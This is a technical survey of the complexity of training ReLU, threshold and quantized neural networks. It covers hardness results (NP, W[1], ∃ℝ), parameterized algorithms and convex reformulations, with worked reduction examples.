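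Conversely, suppose a network with four neurons fits the data. Along each segment from Q to P, the labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the function must bend downwards to leave the value 1 and upwards to level off at 0. A downward bend requires the hyperplane of a neuron with output weight −1, and an upward bend requires one with output weight 1. Every segment therefore crosses a hyperplane of each kind. Since there are only four neurons, at least one kind has at most two, and the hyperplanes of that kind separate P from Q.

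The reduction keeps the dimension unchanged, so the ETH again rules out a running time of f(d) · m^o(d) · poly(N). The proof extends to every constant k ≥ 4. Whether fitting data exactly is FPT in d remains open for k = 2 and k = 3. A 2022 paper by Boob, Dey and Lan implies W[1]-hardness even for k = 2 if the output neuron also applies a ReLU.

### Fitting a convex function

If all output weights are 1, the network computes a convex function. For this case with zero target error, Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm that runs in 2^O(k²d) · poly(N) time, so the exponent of N, the number of data points, no longer depends on d or k.

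A network with k neurons has at most 2^k affine pieces, one for each set I of active neurons. The algorithm assigns data points to pieces one at a time. When it assigns a point (x, y) to piece I, it requires the neurons in I to have nonnegative weighted sums at x that add up to y, and the other neurons to have weighted sums of at most zero at x. These conditions are linear in the k(d+1) unknown weights and biases.

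Trying all 2^k pieces for every data point would take 2^(km) branches. Convexity reduces this number because the output at x can never be less than the total of the weighted sums over any set I. Leaving out an active neuron lowers the total, and so does including an inactive one with a negative sum. After each assignment, the algorithm therefore uses linear programs to find the smallest possible value of this total for every remaining point and every set I:

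1. If the minimum exceeds y, no choice of weights in this branch can fit the point, and the algorithm abandons the branch.
2. If the minimum equals y, the point can go to the piece I without branching.
3. If the minimum is below y for every remaining point and every I, the algorithm picks a point and tries all 2^k pieces.

In the third case, each assignment imposes an equation that some of the previously allowed weights violate, so the set of allowed weights loses at least one dimension. This set starts with k(d+1) dimensions, so no branch has more than k(d+1) + 1 such steps. With two inputs and three neurons, the search tree has at most 8^10 leaves, or about 10^9, for any number of data points. By comparison, the general algorithm's bound of 2^k · m^(dk) is 8 × 10^18 for 1,000 data points.

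This argument fails when the output weights have both signs, because the total over a set I is then no longer a lower bound on the output. Allowing a positive error also makes the problem hard, since the clique reduction above uses a single neuron with output weight 1.

### Results by dimension, neuron count and error

The table assumes a convex or concave loss wherever it gives polynomial time for a positive error.

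| Input dimension d | Neurons k | Zero error | Positive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| constant, 2 or more | unbounded | NP-hard; FPT in k open | NP-hard; FPT in k open |
| unbounded | 1 | polynomial time | W[1]-hard in d |
| unbounded | 2 or 3 | NP-hard; FPT in d open | NP-hard; W[1]-hardness in d expected |
| unbounded | constant, 4 or more | W[1]-hard in d | W[1]-hard in d |
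| unbounded | unbounded, all output weights 1 | FPT in d + k | W[1]-hard in d for k = 1 |

Most of the hardness results for positive error follow from those for zero error. Adding contradictory data points, such as the same input with two different labels, forces a fixed extra error on every network.

Similar results hold for threshold neurons, which output 1 if their weighted sum plus bias is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them form a strip with vertical sides, so the levee reduction works with k = 2(c + n), and training is NP-hard for two-dimensional data. Training is W[1]-hard in d for one threshold neuron with positive error and for two with zero error. Whether training is FPT in k for d = 2 is open here too.

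### Networks with as many neurons as data points

In practice, large networks often fit their training data easily. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern networks with fewer neurons than data points. If the number of neurons k is at least the number of data points m, a network can fit any data in which equal inputs have equal labels, and its weights are easy to compute. We choose a direction u for which u · x differs for all distinct data points, sort the points by this value, and give each point a neuron max(0, u · x − c) that becomes active just before it. Only the first neuron is active at the first point, so that point's label determines the first output weight. The second point's label then determines the second output weight, and so on.

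This method needs 137 neurons for the one-clause instance above, while the hard problem is deciding whether 16 are enough. A user who only wants a small training error has no reason to limit the network to 16 neurons.

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows that training can become a convex problem if the network is large enough. The training objective is the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights (weight decay). The algorithm of Arora and colleagues has to choose k splits of the data, one per neuron, whereas the convex problem includes every possible split, with one candidate neuron for each split and each sign of the output weight. Its penalty is the sum of the lengths of the candidates' weight vectors, which tends to make most of these vectors exactly zero. The candidates with nonzero weights form the trained network.

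The convex program has the same optimal value as the original problem if k is at least m\*, the number of neurons in the program's solution. This number can be small, but the general guarantee is only that some optimal solution has at most m + 1 neurons. For the one-clause instance, with a constant third input to replace the biases, the program has up to 18,634 splits and about 112,000 variables. The guaranteed limit is 138 neurons, so solving the program does not determine whether 16 are enough. Pilanci and Ergen describe their method as an exponential improvement over that of Arora and colleagues, but it solves an easier problem because it does not enforce a small k.

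A low input dimension still matters with this many neurons, because the convex program takes time proportional to d³r³(m/r)^(3r), where r is the rank of the data matrix and is at most d. When r = 9, the number of pixels in a 3 × 3 image filter, m is raised to the 27th power. Pilanci and Ergen therefore also solve a smaller program with randomly sampled splits. They report that this program often finds better solutions than gradient-based training with backpropagation, but it is not guaranteed to find an optimal one.

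Accepting a small additive error removes d from the exponent even when k is small. For suitably bounded weights and data, Goel and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that runs in time 2^O(k⁵/ε²) · poly(d, m) and comes within ε of the smallest average squared error. If some network of the given size fits the data exactly, the exponent falls to about k³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For constant k and ε, both bounds are polynomial in the number of inputs. This does not contradict the hardness of exact training, because ε has to shrink as the hard instances grow, and the running time is exponential in 1/ε. Some exponential dependence on 1/ε is probably unavoidable. For a single neuron, Goel and colleagues rule out a running time of 2^o(1/ε²) · poly(d, m), assuming that dense subgraphs are hard to approximate in subexponential time.

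## Training deeper networks and networks with several outputs

An algorithm can train a network with one hidden layer and one output in two steps. It first guesses the sign of each hidden neuron's output weight and how each neuron splits the data, then solves a convex problem for the weights. This works because each hidden neuron has a single output weight, which the algorithm can rescale to 1 or −1. Adding a second output or a second hidden layer usually gives neurons several outgoing weights, and rescaling can fix only one of them.

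Suppose a neuron sends its value max(0, w · x + b) to two outputs with weights 2 and 3. Doubling w and b and halving the outgoing weights changes those weights to 1 and 1.5 without changing the function. In training, the second weight is still unknown, and it multiplies the unknowns w and b. The conditions for fitting the data therefore contain products of unknowns even when all splits are known, and the remaining problem is no longer convex in general.

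### Polynomial equations over the reals

The natural complexity class for such conditions is ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. Its defining problem is to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a given formula made of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The class contains every problem that can be translated into this one in polynomial time. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

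NP is contained in ∃ℝ because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 restricts a real variable x to the Boolean values 0 and 1. ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe both inclusions are strict. If so, ∃ℝ-complete problems are not in NP, and their yes-instances do not always have short certificates.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs. Their neurons apply the identity instead of the ReLU, and the proof uses the weights as variables. If a path from an input to an output has the weights a and c, a data point with input 1 and label 1 forces a · c = 1. Other data points force sums of weights to be zero. Together, such constraints can express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

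The proof depends on leaving out many of the possible connections between layers. A fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all values from the layer before, would fit the same data easily. Abrahamsen and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that training fully connected networks is just as hard in general. They also sketched a version of the result for ReLU networks but did not prove it.

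### Two inputs and two outputs

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) confirmed the conjecture for ReLU networks in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*. Training is ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, even if the target error is zero and the data have only 13 different labels.

As in the levee proof, the data force the network's function to form stripes across the plane. Here the stripes' directions are fixed, and the steepness of one ramp in each stripe encodes a real number. The heights of the stripes add up where they cross, so a data point at a crossing fixes the sum of the ramps' contributions, which gives a linear equation between the variables. The stripes need two input dimensions to cross.

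Products come from the second output. Both outputs use the same hidden neurons, so they can bend only along the same breaklines, although an output weight of zero can erase a breakline from one of them. A simplified cross-section shows how a shared breakline creates a product. Suppose the two outputs share a breakline at position z, between 0 and 1:

- The first output is 0 up to z and then rises in a straight line to the value 1 at position 1. Its slope is S₁ = 1/(1 − z).
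- The second output falls in a straight line from the value 1 at position 0 to the value 0 at z. Its steepness is S₂ = 1/z.

If we set X = S₁ − 1 and Y = S₂ − 1, then X = z/(1 − z) and Y = (1 − z)/z, so X · Y = 1. For example, if z = 2/3, then X = 2 and Y = 1/2. The actual gadget has five breaklines. Each output bends at four of them, and the outputs share three.

The number of outputs therefore affects the complexity even when d is fixed.

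| Outputs | Input dimension d | Training one hidden layer, with any number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or more | NP-complete |
| 2 or more, all labels on one line | 2 or more | in NP |
| 2 or more | 1 | exact complexity open |
| 2 or more | 2 or more | ∃ℝ-complete |

A convex program can check the signs and splits when the network has one output, so they serve as a certificate. No algorithm of this kind can exist for networks with two outputs unless NP = ∃ℝ. Bertschinger and colleagues say this explains why nobody had managed to extend the algorithm of Arora and colleagues to more complex architectures.

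The hard instances need many neurons but have an ordinary ratio of neurons to data, since the number of data points grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of data points must grow with the number of neurons because a network with at least as many neurons as data points can fit any consistent data. The functions that fit the data are also fairly flat, with a small Lipschitz constant.

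### Irrational weights

A network may need irrational weights to fit rational data. Combining X = Y + Y with X · Y = 1 gives 2Y² = 1, so Y = 1/√2 and X = √2. The breakline in the simplified cross-section must therefore lie at z = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. A neuron with rational weights and a rational bias cannot have its breakline there.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that for every algebraic number α (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), there is a training instance that a network can fit using weights built from α and rational numbers, but not using weights from any number system that lacks α. Numerical methods cannot represent such solutions exactly, however many digits they use.

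Even rational solutions can be too long to write down. Starting from x₀ = 2 and squaring 20 times gives a number with about a million binary digits, although the 21 equations that describe it fit on a page.

In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) therefore study a version of training in which the weights must be rational and their total length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the instance. An instance that only irrational weights can fit exactly now has the answer no. Training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete. The weights are a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time by computing the loss exactly, because a ReLU network lengthens numbers only moderately from layer to layer. In a network that squares its values, the numbers can double in length in every layer and reach a billion digits after 30 layers. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that training is #P-hard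 for any fixed polynomial activation function of degree two or more, although their proof uses an unusual loss function.

Smooth activation functions cause a different problem for exact training. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) extends the ∃ℝ results to other functions by allowing those functions in the formulas. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that when the formulas can include the exponential function, for example, it is not clear that any algorithm can decide whether such a formula has a solution.

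ReLU training is ∃ℝ-complete only if the answer has to be exact. Bertschinger and colleagues expect rounded weights to be good enough in many cases, but they know of no proof that approximate training is in NP. In *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming*, Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta (2018) round the weights to a grid and express approximate training as a linear program. The program's size is linear in the number of data points but exponential in the size of the network.

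The usual goal of gradient descent is a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* shows that even deciding whether given weights are a local minimum can be W[1]-hard in the number of trainable parameters, for a family of shallow convolutional ReLU networks.

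### Three neurons in two layers

In the ∃ℝ-hardness proof, the number of neurons can grow. If the number of inputs can grow instead, training is NP-hard with only three neurons. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018) proved this in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* for two ReLU neurons that feed into a third. They treat the third neuron as a second hidden layer, but it can equally be seen as an output neuron with a ReLU.

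The reduction starts from two finite point sets, P and Q. The question is whether two hyperplanes exist such that every point of Q lies on the positive side of both and every point of P lies on the negative side of at least one. The points of Q get the label 1 and those of P the label 0. If a₁(x) and a₂(x) are the affine functions that define suitable hyperplanes, the network

max(0, 1 − max(0, −C · a₁(x)) − max(0, −C · a₂(x)))

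fits all the labels for a large enough constant C. On Q, both inner neurons are inactive and the output is 1. On P, at least one of them subtracts 1 or more, and the outer ReLU turns the result into 0. Two added input dimensions with 12 more data points ensure that a network can fit the data only if such hyperplanes exist.

The reduction does not carry over to a plain sum of two neurons, because without the outer ReLU the inner neurons would have to subtract exactly 1 at every point of P. Goel and colleagues proved hardness for that sum and point out that neither result implies the other.

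Boob and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for training the same three-neuron network when the input dimension d is constant. Constant-size training therefore has to mean that the input dimension and the number of neurons are both fixed, and only the amount of data grows.

### Hidden neurons with one outgoing edge

Brand and colleagues extended polynomial-time training to a much larger family of constant-size networks. Their result, first published in 2023 and included in the July 2026 full version, allows any number of hidden layers and outputs, as long as each hidden neuron has only one outgoing edge. The hidden neurons therefore form separate trees, one for each output. Inputs may have any number of outgoing edges.

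If each hidden neuron has only one outgoing edge, we can rescale every weight after the first layer to 1 or −1. We start at the last hidden layer and work backwards, moving the absolute value of each neuron's outgoing weight into its bias and incoming weights. Only the first-layer weights and the biases can still be arbitrary real numbers. If a neuron had two outgoing edges, the ratio of their weights would remain unknown, as in the example with weights 2 and 3.

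The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Try every combination of signs for the weights after the first layer.
2. For each first-layer neuron, try every split of the data by a hyperplane into active and inactive points, as for one hidden layer.
3. For each deeper neuron, group the data points by the activation pattern of the earlier neurons that lead to it. Within a group, the neuron's weighted sum is a single affine function of the network's input, so a hyperplane again separates the active points from the inactive ones. Try every combination of splits, one per group.
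4. For each complete set of guesses, minimise the squared error over the first-layer weights and all biases, with linear constraints that keep every data point on the guessed side. This is a convex quadratic program.

In a network with s hidden and output neurons, x earlier neurons can produce up to 2^x groups, each with m^O(d) splits. The total running time is m^O(d · s · 2^s) · poly(N), which is polynomial when d and s are constant. Froese and colleagues showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even a single neuron cannot be trained in m^o(d) time, so the exponent must grow with d.

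The algorithm is far from practical. For the three-neuron network of Boob and colleagues and 100 data points in the plane, each of the two first-layer neurons can split the points in up to 9,902 ways. If these two neurons divide the points into four groups of 25, the third neuron can split each group in up to 602 ways. Including the possible signs of three weights, the algorithm would have to solve about 10^20 quadratic programs, which would take about three billion years at 1,000 programs per second.

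### Copying neurons to make a network trainable

Most ordinary architectures violate the condition, because a fully connected layer sends each neuron's value to every neuron in the next layer. Brand and colleagues show how to replace any such architecture with one that satisfies the condition. Starting with the last hidden layer, they replace each neuron that has several outgoing edges with one copy per edge. Each copy has the same incoming edges as the original. The number of layers stays the same.

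If all copies keep the original weights, the new network computes the same function as the original, so it is at least as expressive and its smallest training error is no larger. The new network's optimal weights can be found in polynomial time if the original architecture has constant size.

The price is the number of neurons. For ℓ−1 fully connected hidden layers of width w and o outputs, the new network has

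o · (w + w² + … + w^(ℓ−1))

hidden neurons. Three hidden layers of four neurons with two outputs grow from 12 hidden neurons to 168. The number s, which includes the outputs, is then 170, so the bound on the running time has a factor of 2^170 in the exponent of m.

The new network may also fit data that the original cannot. For example, a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs cannot fit the labels (1, 0) at x = −1, (0, 0) at x = 0 and (0, 1) at x = 1, because both outputs are multiples of the same neuron's value. After copying, the two outputs can be max(0, −x) and max(0, x), which fit all three points. So the method does not find the best weights for the original architecture, and Brand and colleagues caution that the larger network may do worse on new data.

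### The open case of constant size

Brand and colleagues leave open whether ReLU training can be solved in polynomial time for constant-size architectures that contain hidden neurons with more than one outgoing edge. The smallest such architectures have one hidden layer and two outputs. The ∃ℝ-completeness result does not answer the question, because it concerns networks whose size grows with the instance. The July 2026 version of the paper still lists the problem as open, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

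A positive answer for the yes-or-no version seems to follow from known algorithms for polynomial inequalities, which take polynomial time when the number of variables and the degree are constant. Each data point has at most 2^k activation patterns, so the conditions for all patterns and data points involve only polynomially many polynomials in the unknown weights. An algorithm can list every combination of signs that these polynomials take. Each combination determines the activation pattern of every data point, which makes the squared error a single polynomial that the algorithm can compare with the target error. This argument would not give a practical method, and the optimal weights could still be irrational.

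Brand and colleagues use a simpler form of this argument for linear (identity) activations, which need no case distinction. Fully connected linear networks are easy to train at any size and depth because they compute a single affine map, so training is a form of linear regression. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed that training is ∃ℝ-complete in general when edges are missing. The complexity is open for a constant number of hidden and output neurons with arbitrarily many inputs. Brand and colleagues solve the cases where the network has an "untangling". An untangling consists of disjoint connected blocks, one for each input and each output, with a direct edge between two blocks whenever the input can reach the output. The weight of that edge can set the input's influence on the output independently of all other input-output pairs, so training is again a regression problem. Every single-output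 network has an untangling. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but takes k^O(k) · n time for a network with n nodes and k hidden neurons.

### Random inputs

All the hardness results above rely on carefully placed data points. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, instead assume that the inputs are random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and that an unknown ReLU network without biases produced the labels without noise. The goal is a network whose expected squared error on new inputs is at most ε, whereas the earlier results concern error on the training data.

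Their running time depends on the following parameters:

- the number of hidden neurons k and the number of layers ℓ
- the rank r of the first weight matrix, which is the number of input directions that affect the output
- the network's Lipschitz constant
- the largest spectral norm of a weight matrix, meaning the most it can stretch a vector
- the permitted error ε

The algorithm is FPT in these parameters. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time grows only like d², and the number of samples grows like d, at any depth. If the product of the spectral norms is constant, the running time is about

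d² · exp(O(r³k²/ε² + rk³)).

For r = 2, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10^5,600 even if the constant hidden in the O is 1. The result removes the input dimension from the exponent, but a factor this large makes the training method unusable.

The main step is to find the r relevant directions. Suppose the unknown network has 1,000 inputs and computes |x₁|. If we keep only the samples with a label above 2, x₁² is above 4 in all of them, while the other 999 coordinates still have an average square of 1, so the covariance matrix of these samples reveals the direction of x₁. For general networks, such a filter finds at least one relevant direction, and Chen and colleagues repeat the process with more elaborate filters to find the rest. They then search over a grid of networks that depend only on these few directions.

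Filtering by the label gives the algorithm an advantage over a broad class of methods that use only noisy averages of the product of the label and some function of the input. This class includes some idealised forms of gradient descent. Earlier work showed that such methods cannot learn networks with one hidden layer of k neurons in d^o(k) time, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

Some dependence on the Lipschitz constant is necessary. A network with three hidden neurons can be zero except on a thin wedge of inputs, and a steeper function allows a thinner wedge. If the samples miss the wedge, they contain no information about the function there.

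The assumption about the labels also matters. In the clique reduction for a single neuron, no neuron fits all the data, and the hard part is choosing which points to fit. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) addresses an intermediate setting, with Gaussian inputs and a single neuron but labels that need not come from any network.

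## Training networks with quantized weights

Exact training can require irrational weights, but hardware stores every number in finitely many bits. Quantization restricts the numbers in a network to a small set of integers, which saves time and energy. Ganian et al. cite a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues in which training with 4-bit numbers was about as accurate as training at ordinary precision. Quantization also changes which limits on the architecture make training easier. Some training problems that are easy with real weights become hard, and vice versa.

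### The fully quantized model

Ganian et al. study full quantization, where the weights, biases, data and neuron values all come from the same q consecutive integers. These are 0 and 1 for q = 2, −1 to 1 for q = 3, and −7 to 8 for q = 16, the 4-bit case. Every neuron, including the output neurons, subtracts its bias from its weighted sum, applies the ReLU, and caps the result at the largest allowed value. The error is the number of data points with at least one wrong output, and the problem is to decide whether the network can achieve an error of at most γ. The architecture is part of the problem's input, and neighbouring layers need not be fully connected.

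For q = 2, a neuron outputs 1 if at least one (bias 0) or at least two (bias 1) of its inputs with weight 1 are active. Switching on another input therefore never switches a neuron off, so no binary network of any size can fit the first section's training example, where the label is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. For q = 3, two neurons fit it as before, because weights can be −1.

Quantized training is in NP because the weights and biases themselves serve as the certificate, as they do for rational weights of bounded length. Training with real weights, by contrast, is ∃ℝ-complete.

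If the activation function is not a ReLU, quantizing only the weights may not be enough to make a network's error efficient to check. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* builds deep networks with weights 0, 1 and −1 whose activation functions can multiply numbers, so values can become exponentially long, as they do with polynomial activations. If a conjecture about polynomials holds and NP has no efficient randomised algorithms, no efficient algorithm can check whether given weights reach the target error. The paper concludes that this training problem is not in NP, but its proof only rules out using the weights as the certificate. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a network can be evaluated in polynomial time if every activation function rounds its output to a limited number of bits, which removes the obstacle.

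### Training a single binary neuron

A linear program can decide whether a single neuron with real weights can fit the data exactly, but the same question is NP-hard when the weights are binary. Ganian et al. prove this hardness by reduction from Exact Set Cover, the problem of choosing sets from a list so that every element is in exactly one chosen set.

In this example, the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}. The network has one input per set, three extra inputs r, s and t, no hidden layer and one output neuron. A weight of 1 on a set's input means we choose the set.

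| Inputs equal to 1 | Label | What the labels enforce |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | |
| s | 0 | |
| r, s | 1 | The bias is 1 |
| A | 0 | At most one chosen set contains element 1 |
| A, t | 1 | At least one does |
| A, B | 0 | At most one chosen set contains element 2 |
| A, B, t | 1 | At least one does |
| B, C | 0 | At most one chosen set contains element 3 |
| B, C, t | 1 | At least one does |

With bias 1, the neuron needs two active inputs of weight 1. The input t can supply only one of them, so a chosen set must supply the other. Here A and C must have weight 1 and B weight 0, which gives the exact cover {1, 2}, {3}.

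The hard instances have ℓ = 1, no hidden neurons, one output and γ = 0. Training is therefore para-NP-hard even when we combine depth, width, number of outputs and error into one parameter, so bounding depth and width does not make it tractable. The same reduction shows that training is W[1]-hard in the number of weights equal to 1, so looking for sparse solutions does not help either.

The output neuron in this proof has many incoming connections. A different reduction, from a version of 3-SAT, shows that training stays NP-hard if every neuron has at most three incoming and three outgoing connections. It uses one hidden layer, four data points and zero error. (The theorem states a limit of two incoming connections, but the clause outputs in the proof have three.)

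### Two inputs and many outputs

The reductions so far need many inputs. Training is also NP-hard with two binary inputs, one hidden layer and zero error. For a 3-SAT formula, the network has one hidden neuron per literal, so each variable y has one neuron for "y" and one for "not y". Both inputs feed into all hidden neurons. Each variable has an output connected to its two literals, and each clause has an output connected to its three literals. There are only three data points:

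| Input | Label of every variable output | Label of every clause output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A satisfying assignment gives suitable weights and biases. All weights are 1, the hidden neurons of true literals have bias 0, and those of false literals have bias 1. With one active input, only the true literals are active, which is enough to satisfy every clause. With two active inputs, all literals are active. The variable outputs have bias 1, so they are active only when there are two active inputs.

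Conversely, suppose a network fits the data. If both literals of a variable were active at (1, 0), they would still be active at (1, 1), and the variable's output would be the same at both inputs. The labels for these inputs differ, so at most one of the two literals is active at (1, 0). Every clause output is 1 at (1, 0), so each clause contains an active literal. Setting the active literals to true therefore satisfies the formula.

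Froese and Hertrich proved that training a network with two real inputs and one output is NP-hard. Their proof uses many data points, but two binary inputs allow only four different input vectors, so here the difficulty comes from the outputs.

### Contradictory labels

Even when both the width and the number of inputs are bounded, contradictory data can make training hard. Ganian et al. prove that training on such data is W[2]-hard in the input dimension d, even without a hidden layer. They reduce from Hitting Set, the problem of choosing a given number of elements that include at least one member of every set in a list.

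The earlier Dominating Set example has this form, with two vertices to choose and the sets {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5}. The network has one output per set, one input for each of the two choices, and a third input z. The data are as follows:

- For each choice input and each vertex, one data point has only that input active. Its label marks the sets that contain the vertex.
- One data point has both choice inputs active, and all five labels are 1.
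- One data point has only z active, and all five labels are 1. This forces every bias to be 0.

The five data points for one choice input have the same input vector but different labels, so a network can fit at most one of them. With 12 data points and γ = 8, the network has to fit exactly one point for each choice input and both of the last two points. Choosing vertices 2 and 4 gives the labels (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which together activate every output.

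The published construction lacks the input z and needs it added. Without z, the output for a set that neither vertex hits could have bias 1 and two weights of 1. This output would be 0 for each choice input alone and 1 for both together, so the network could fit the labels without a hitting set.

### Combining three parameters

For any fixed q, training is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when parameterized by d, w and either the number of outputs o or the error γ.

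| Parameters | Complexity |
|---|---|
| d, w, o | FPT |
| d, w, γ | FPT |
| d, w | W[2]-hard in d, without a hidden layer |
| ℓ, w, o, γ | NP-hard for ℓ = 1, no hidden neurons, o = 1, γ = 0 |
| d, ℓ, γ | NP-hard for d = 2, ℓ = 2, γ = 0 |
| d, o | open |

The input dimension is necessary in both combinations, and d and w are not enough without a third parameter. If the third parameter is the error, the width is also necessary, and depth cannot replace it. It is not known whether the width is necessary when the number of outputs is bounded.

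The third parameter limits how many contradictory labels the algorithm must consider. There are at most q^d input vectors, and a network can fit at most one label for each. There are at most q^o possible labels with o outputs. If the allowed error is γ, no input vector can have more than γ + 1 different labels, since a network would misfit all but one of them. The algorithm tries every way of choosing one label, or none, for each input vector. For two binary inputs and three binary outputs, this gives at most 9^4 = 6,561 cases. Each case is a training problem with zero error and at most q^d data points.

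If neither o nor γ is bounded, an input vector can have up to m labels, which gives at most (m + 1)^(q^d) cases. This is still polynomial for constant d, so training is in XP when parameterized by d and w.

### Treewidth instead of width

Both positive results still hold if we replace the network's width with the treewidth of its architecture, viewed as an undirected graph. A tree decomposition arranges sets of vertices, called bags, in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one. The treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions, so a graph with small treewidth can be split into pieces by removing small groups of vertices.

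A fully connected network might have two inputs, hidden layers of 2, 1,000 and 2 neurons, and one output. For each neuron in the middle layer, we make a bag that contains it and the four neurons of the two small hidden layers. We add a bag for each input that also contains the first hidden layer, and a bag for the output that also contains the last hidden layer. No bag has more than five neurons, so the treewidth is 4, although the width is 1,000. The treewidth would still be 4 if the middle layer had a million neurons.

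The treewidth is never more than twice the width if the network has a hidden layer, because bags made of two neighbouring hidden layers give a valid decomposition. (The conference version of the paper states that it never exceeds the width, but a fully connected network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs has treewidth 3.)

### Removing weights that cancel out

Algorithms for graphs of small treewidth go through the bags one by one and store a summary of the part of the graph already covered. For training, this summary must include each neuron's partial weighted sum. A neuron with thousands of incoming connections could have thousands of different partial sums, so the number of possible summaries would grow too fast with the size of the network for the algorithm to be FPT.

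Ganian et al. solve this by proving that if a network fits data with p different input vectors, then some network with the same architecture fits the data with at most (qp)^O(p) non-zero incoming weights per neuron.

In a binary network, a neuron needs at most two active inputs of weight 1 to output 1. For each input vector on which the neuron outputs 1, we can keep up to two such connections and set all other weights to 0. This leaves the neuron with at most 2p non-zero weights, where p is the number of input vectors.

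Negative weights make the argument harder because contributions can cancel. Suppose q = 3 and there are two input vectors. Each incoming connection contributes a pair of numbers to the neuron's sums, one for each input vector. If 1,000 connections contribute (1, 0), another 1,000 contribute (0, 1) and another 1,000 contribute (−1, −1), the total is (0, 0). Adding them in this order gives partial sums as large as (1000, 1000). If we instead add one connection of each kind in turn, the partial sums cycle through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The connections between two equal partial sums contribute nothing in total, so we can set their weights to 0.

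Steinitz's lemma, from 1913, guarantees that a suitable order always exists. If vectors in p dimensions have norm at most 1 and add up to zero, we can order them so that every partial sum has norm at most p. (Steinitz's own bound was 2p, which Sevast'janov later improved.) Eisenbrand and Weismantel (2017), in *Proximity results and faster algorithms for Integer Programming using the Steinitz Lemma*, summarise a short proof that builds the order from the end:

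1. For a remaining set of j vectors, keep coefficients between 0 and 1 that add up to j − p and make the weighted sum of the vectors zero.
2. The plain sum of the set then equals the sum with each coefficient c replaced by 1 − c. These new coefficients add up to p, so the norm is at most p.
3. To remove a vector, scale the coefficients down until they add up to j − 1 − p, and move to a corner of the set of possible solutions. There are p + 1 equations, so at most p + 1 coefficients lie strictly between 0 and 1. If none were 0, the total would be too large. At least one coefficient is therefore 0, and its vector comes last in the order.

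In the training problem, the contributions are integers of size at most q². After reordering, each coordinate of a partial sum lies between −q²p and q²p, so there are at most (2q²p + 1)^p different partial sums. A neuron with many more non-zero weights than this must repeat a partial sum, so some of its weights are unnecessary.

The total is usually not zero, so the proof adds vectors that cancel it. It also relies on being able to move sums far below zero or far above the largest allowed value closer to the allowed range without changing the neuron's output. The bound is about 2(2q²p + 1)^p non-zero weights. For q = 3 and two inputs, p is at most 9 and the bound is about 1.6 × 10^20, far more than any real neuron has. The bound is useful for the theory because it does not depend on the size of the network.

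Eisenbrand and Weismantel use the lemma in a similar way to solve integer programs with few equations. They order the columns that make up a solution so that the partial sums stay close to a straight line from zero to the target, which leaves fewer points to search.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm for zero error computes a tree decomposition and processes its bags from the leaves to the root. For each bag, it stores which combinations of the following values are possible:

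- the biases of the neurons in the bag and the weights between them
- for each input vector, the part of each neuron's sum that comes from neurons already processed
- for each input vector, the part that must still come from the rest of the network

When a neuron appears in no further bags, its sums must be complete. If it is an output neuron, the algorithm also checks its values against the labels.

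For treewidth tw, the running time is q^O(tw² + tw · q^O(d)) · poly(N), which is doubly exponential in d. Ten binary inputs have 1,024 possible input vectors, so even if each partial sum had only two possible values, one neuron could need 2^1024 table entries, or about 10^308. The result therefore classifies the problem but does not provide a practical training method.

### Why the set of values must be small

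The algorithm is also FPT if q is added as a parameter, but it needs some bound on q. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* allows each instance to include a list of permitted values for each weight, and these lists can be long. Training is then NP-hard with one input, one output and a single data point. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Each number becomes a hidden neuron whose incoming weight is either 0 or that number.

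That reduction depends on very large weights, but training is also hard with moderately large ones. Suppose each variable takes a value from 1 to n, and each constraint allows only certain pairs of values for two of the variables. Each variable becomes a hidden neuron whose incoming weight is the variable's value. Each constraint becomes an output that receives u + 2n · v, where u and v are the values of its two variables. For n = 10, u = 3 and v = 7, the output is 143. A specially designed loss function can recover both values from this number and check whether the pair is allowed.

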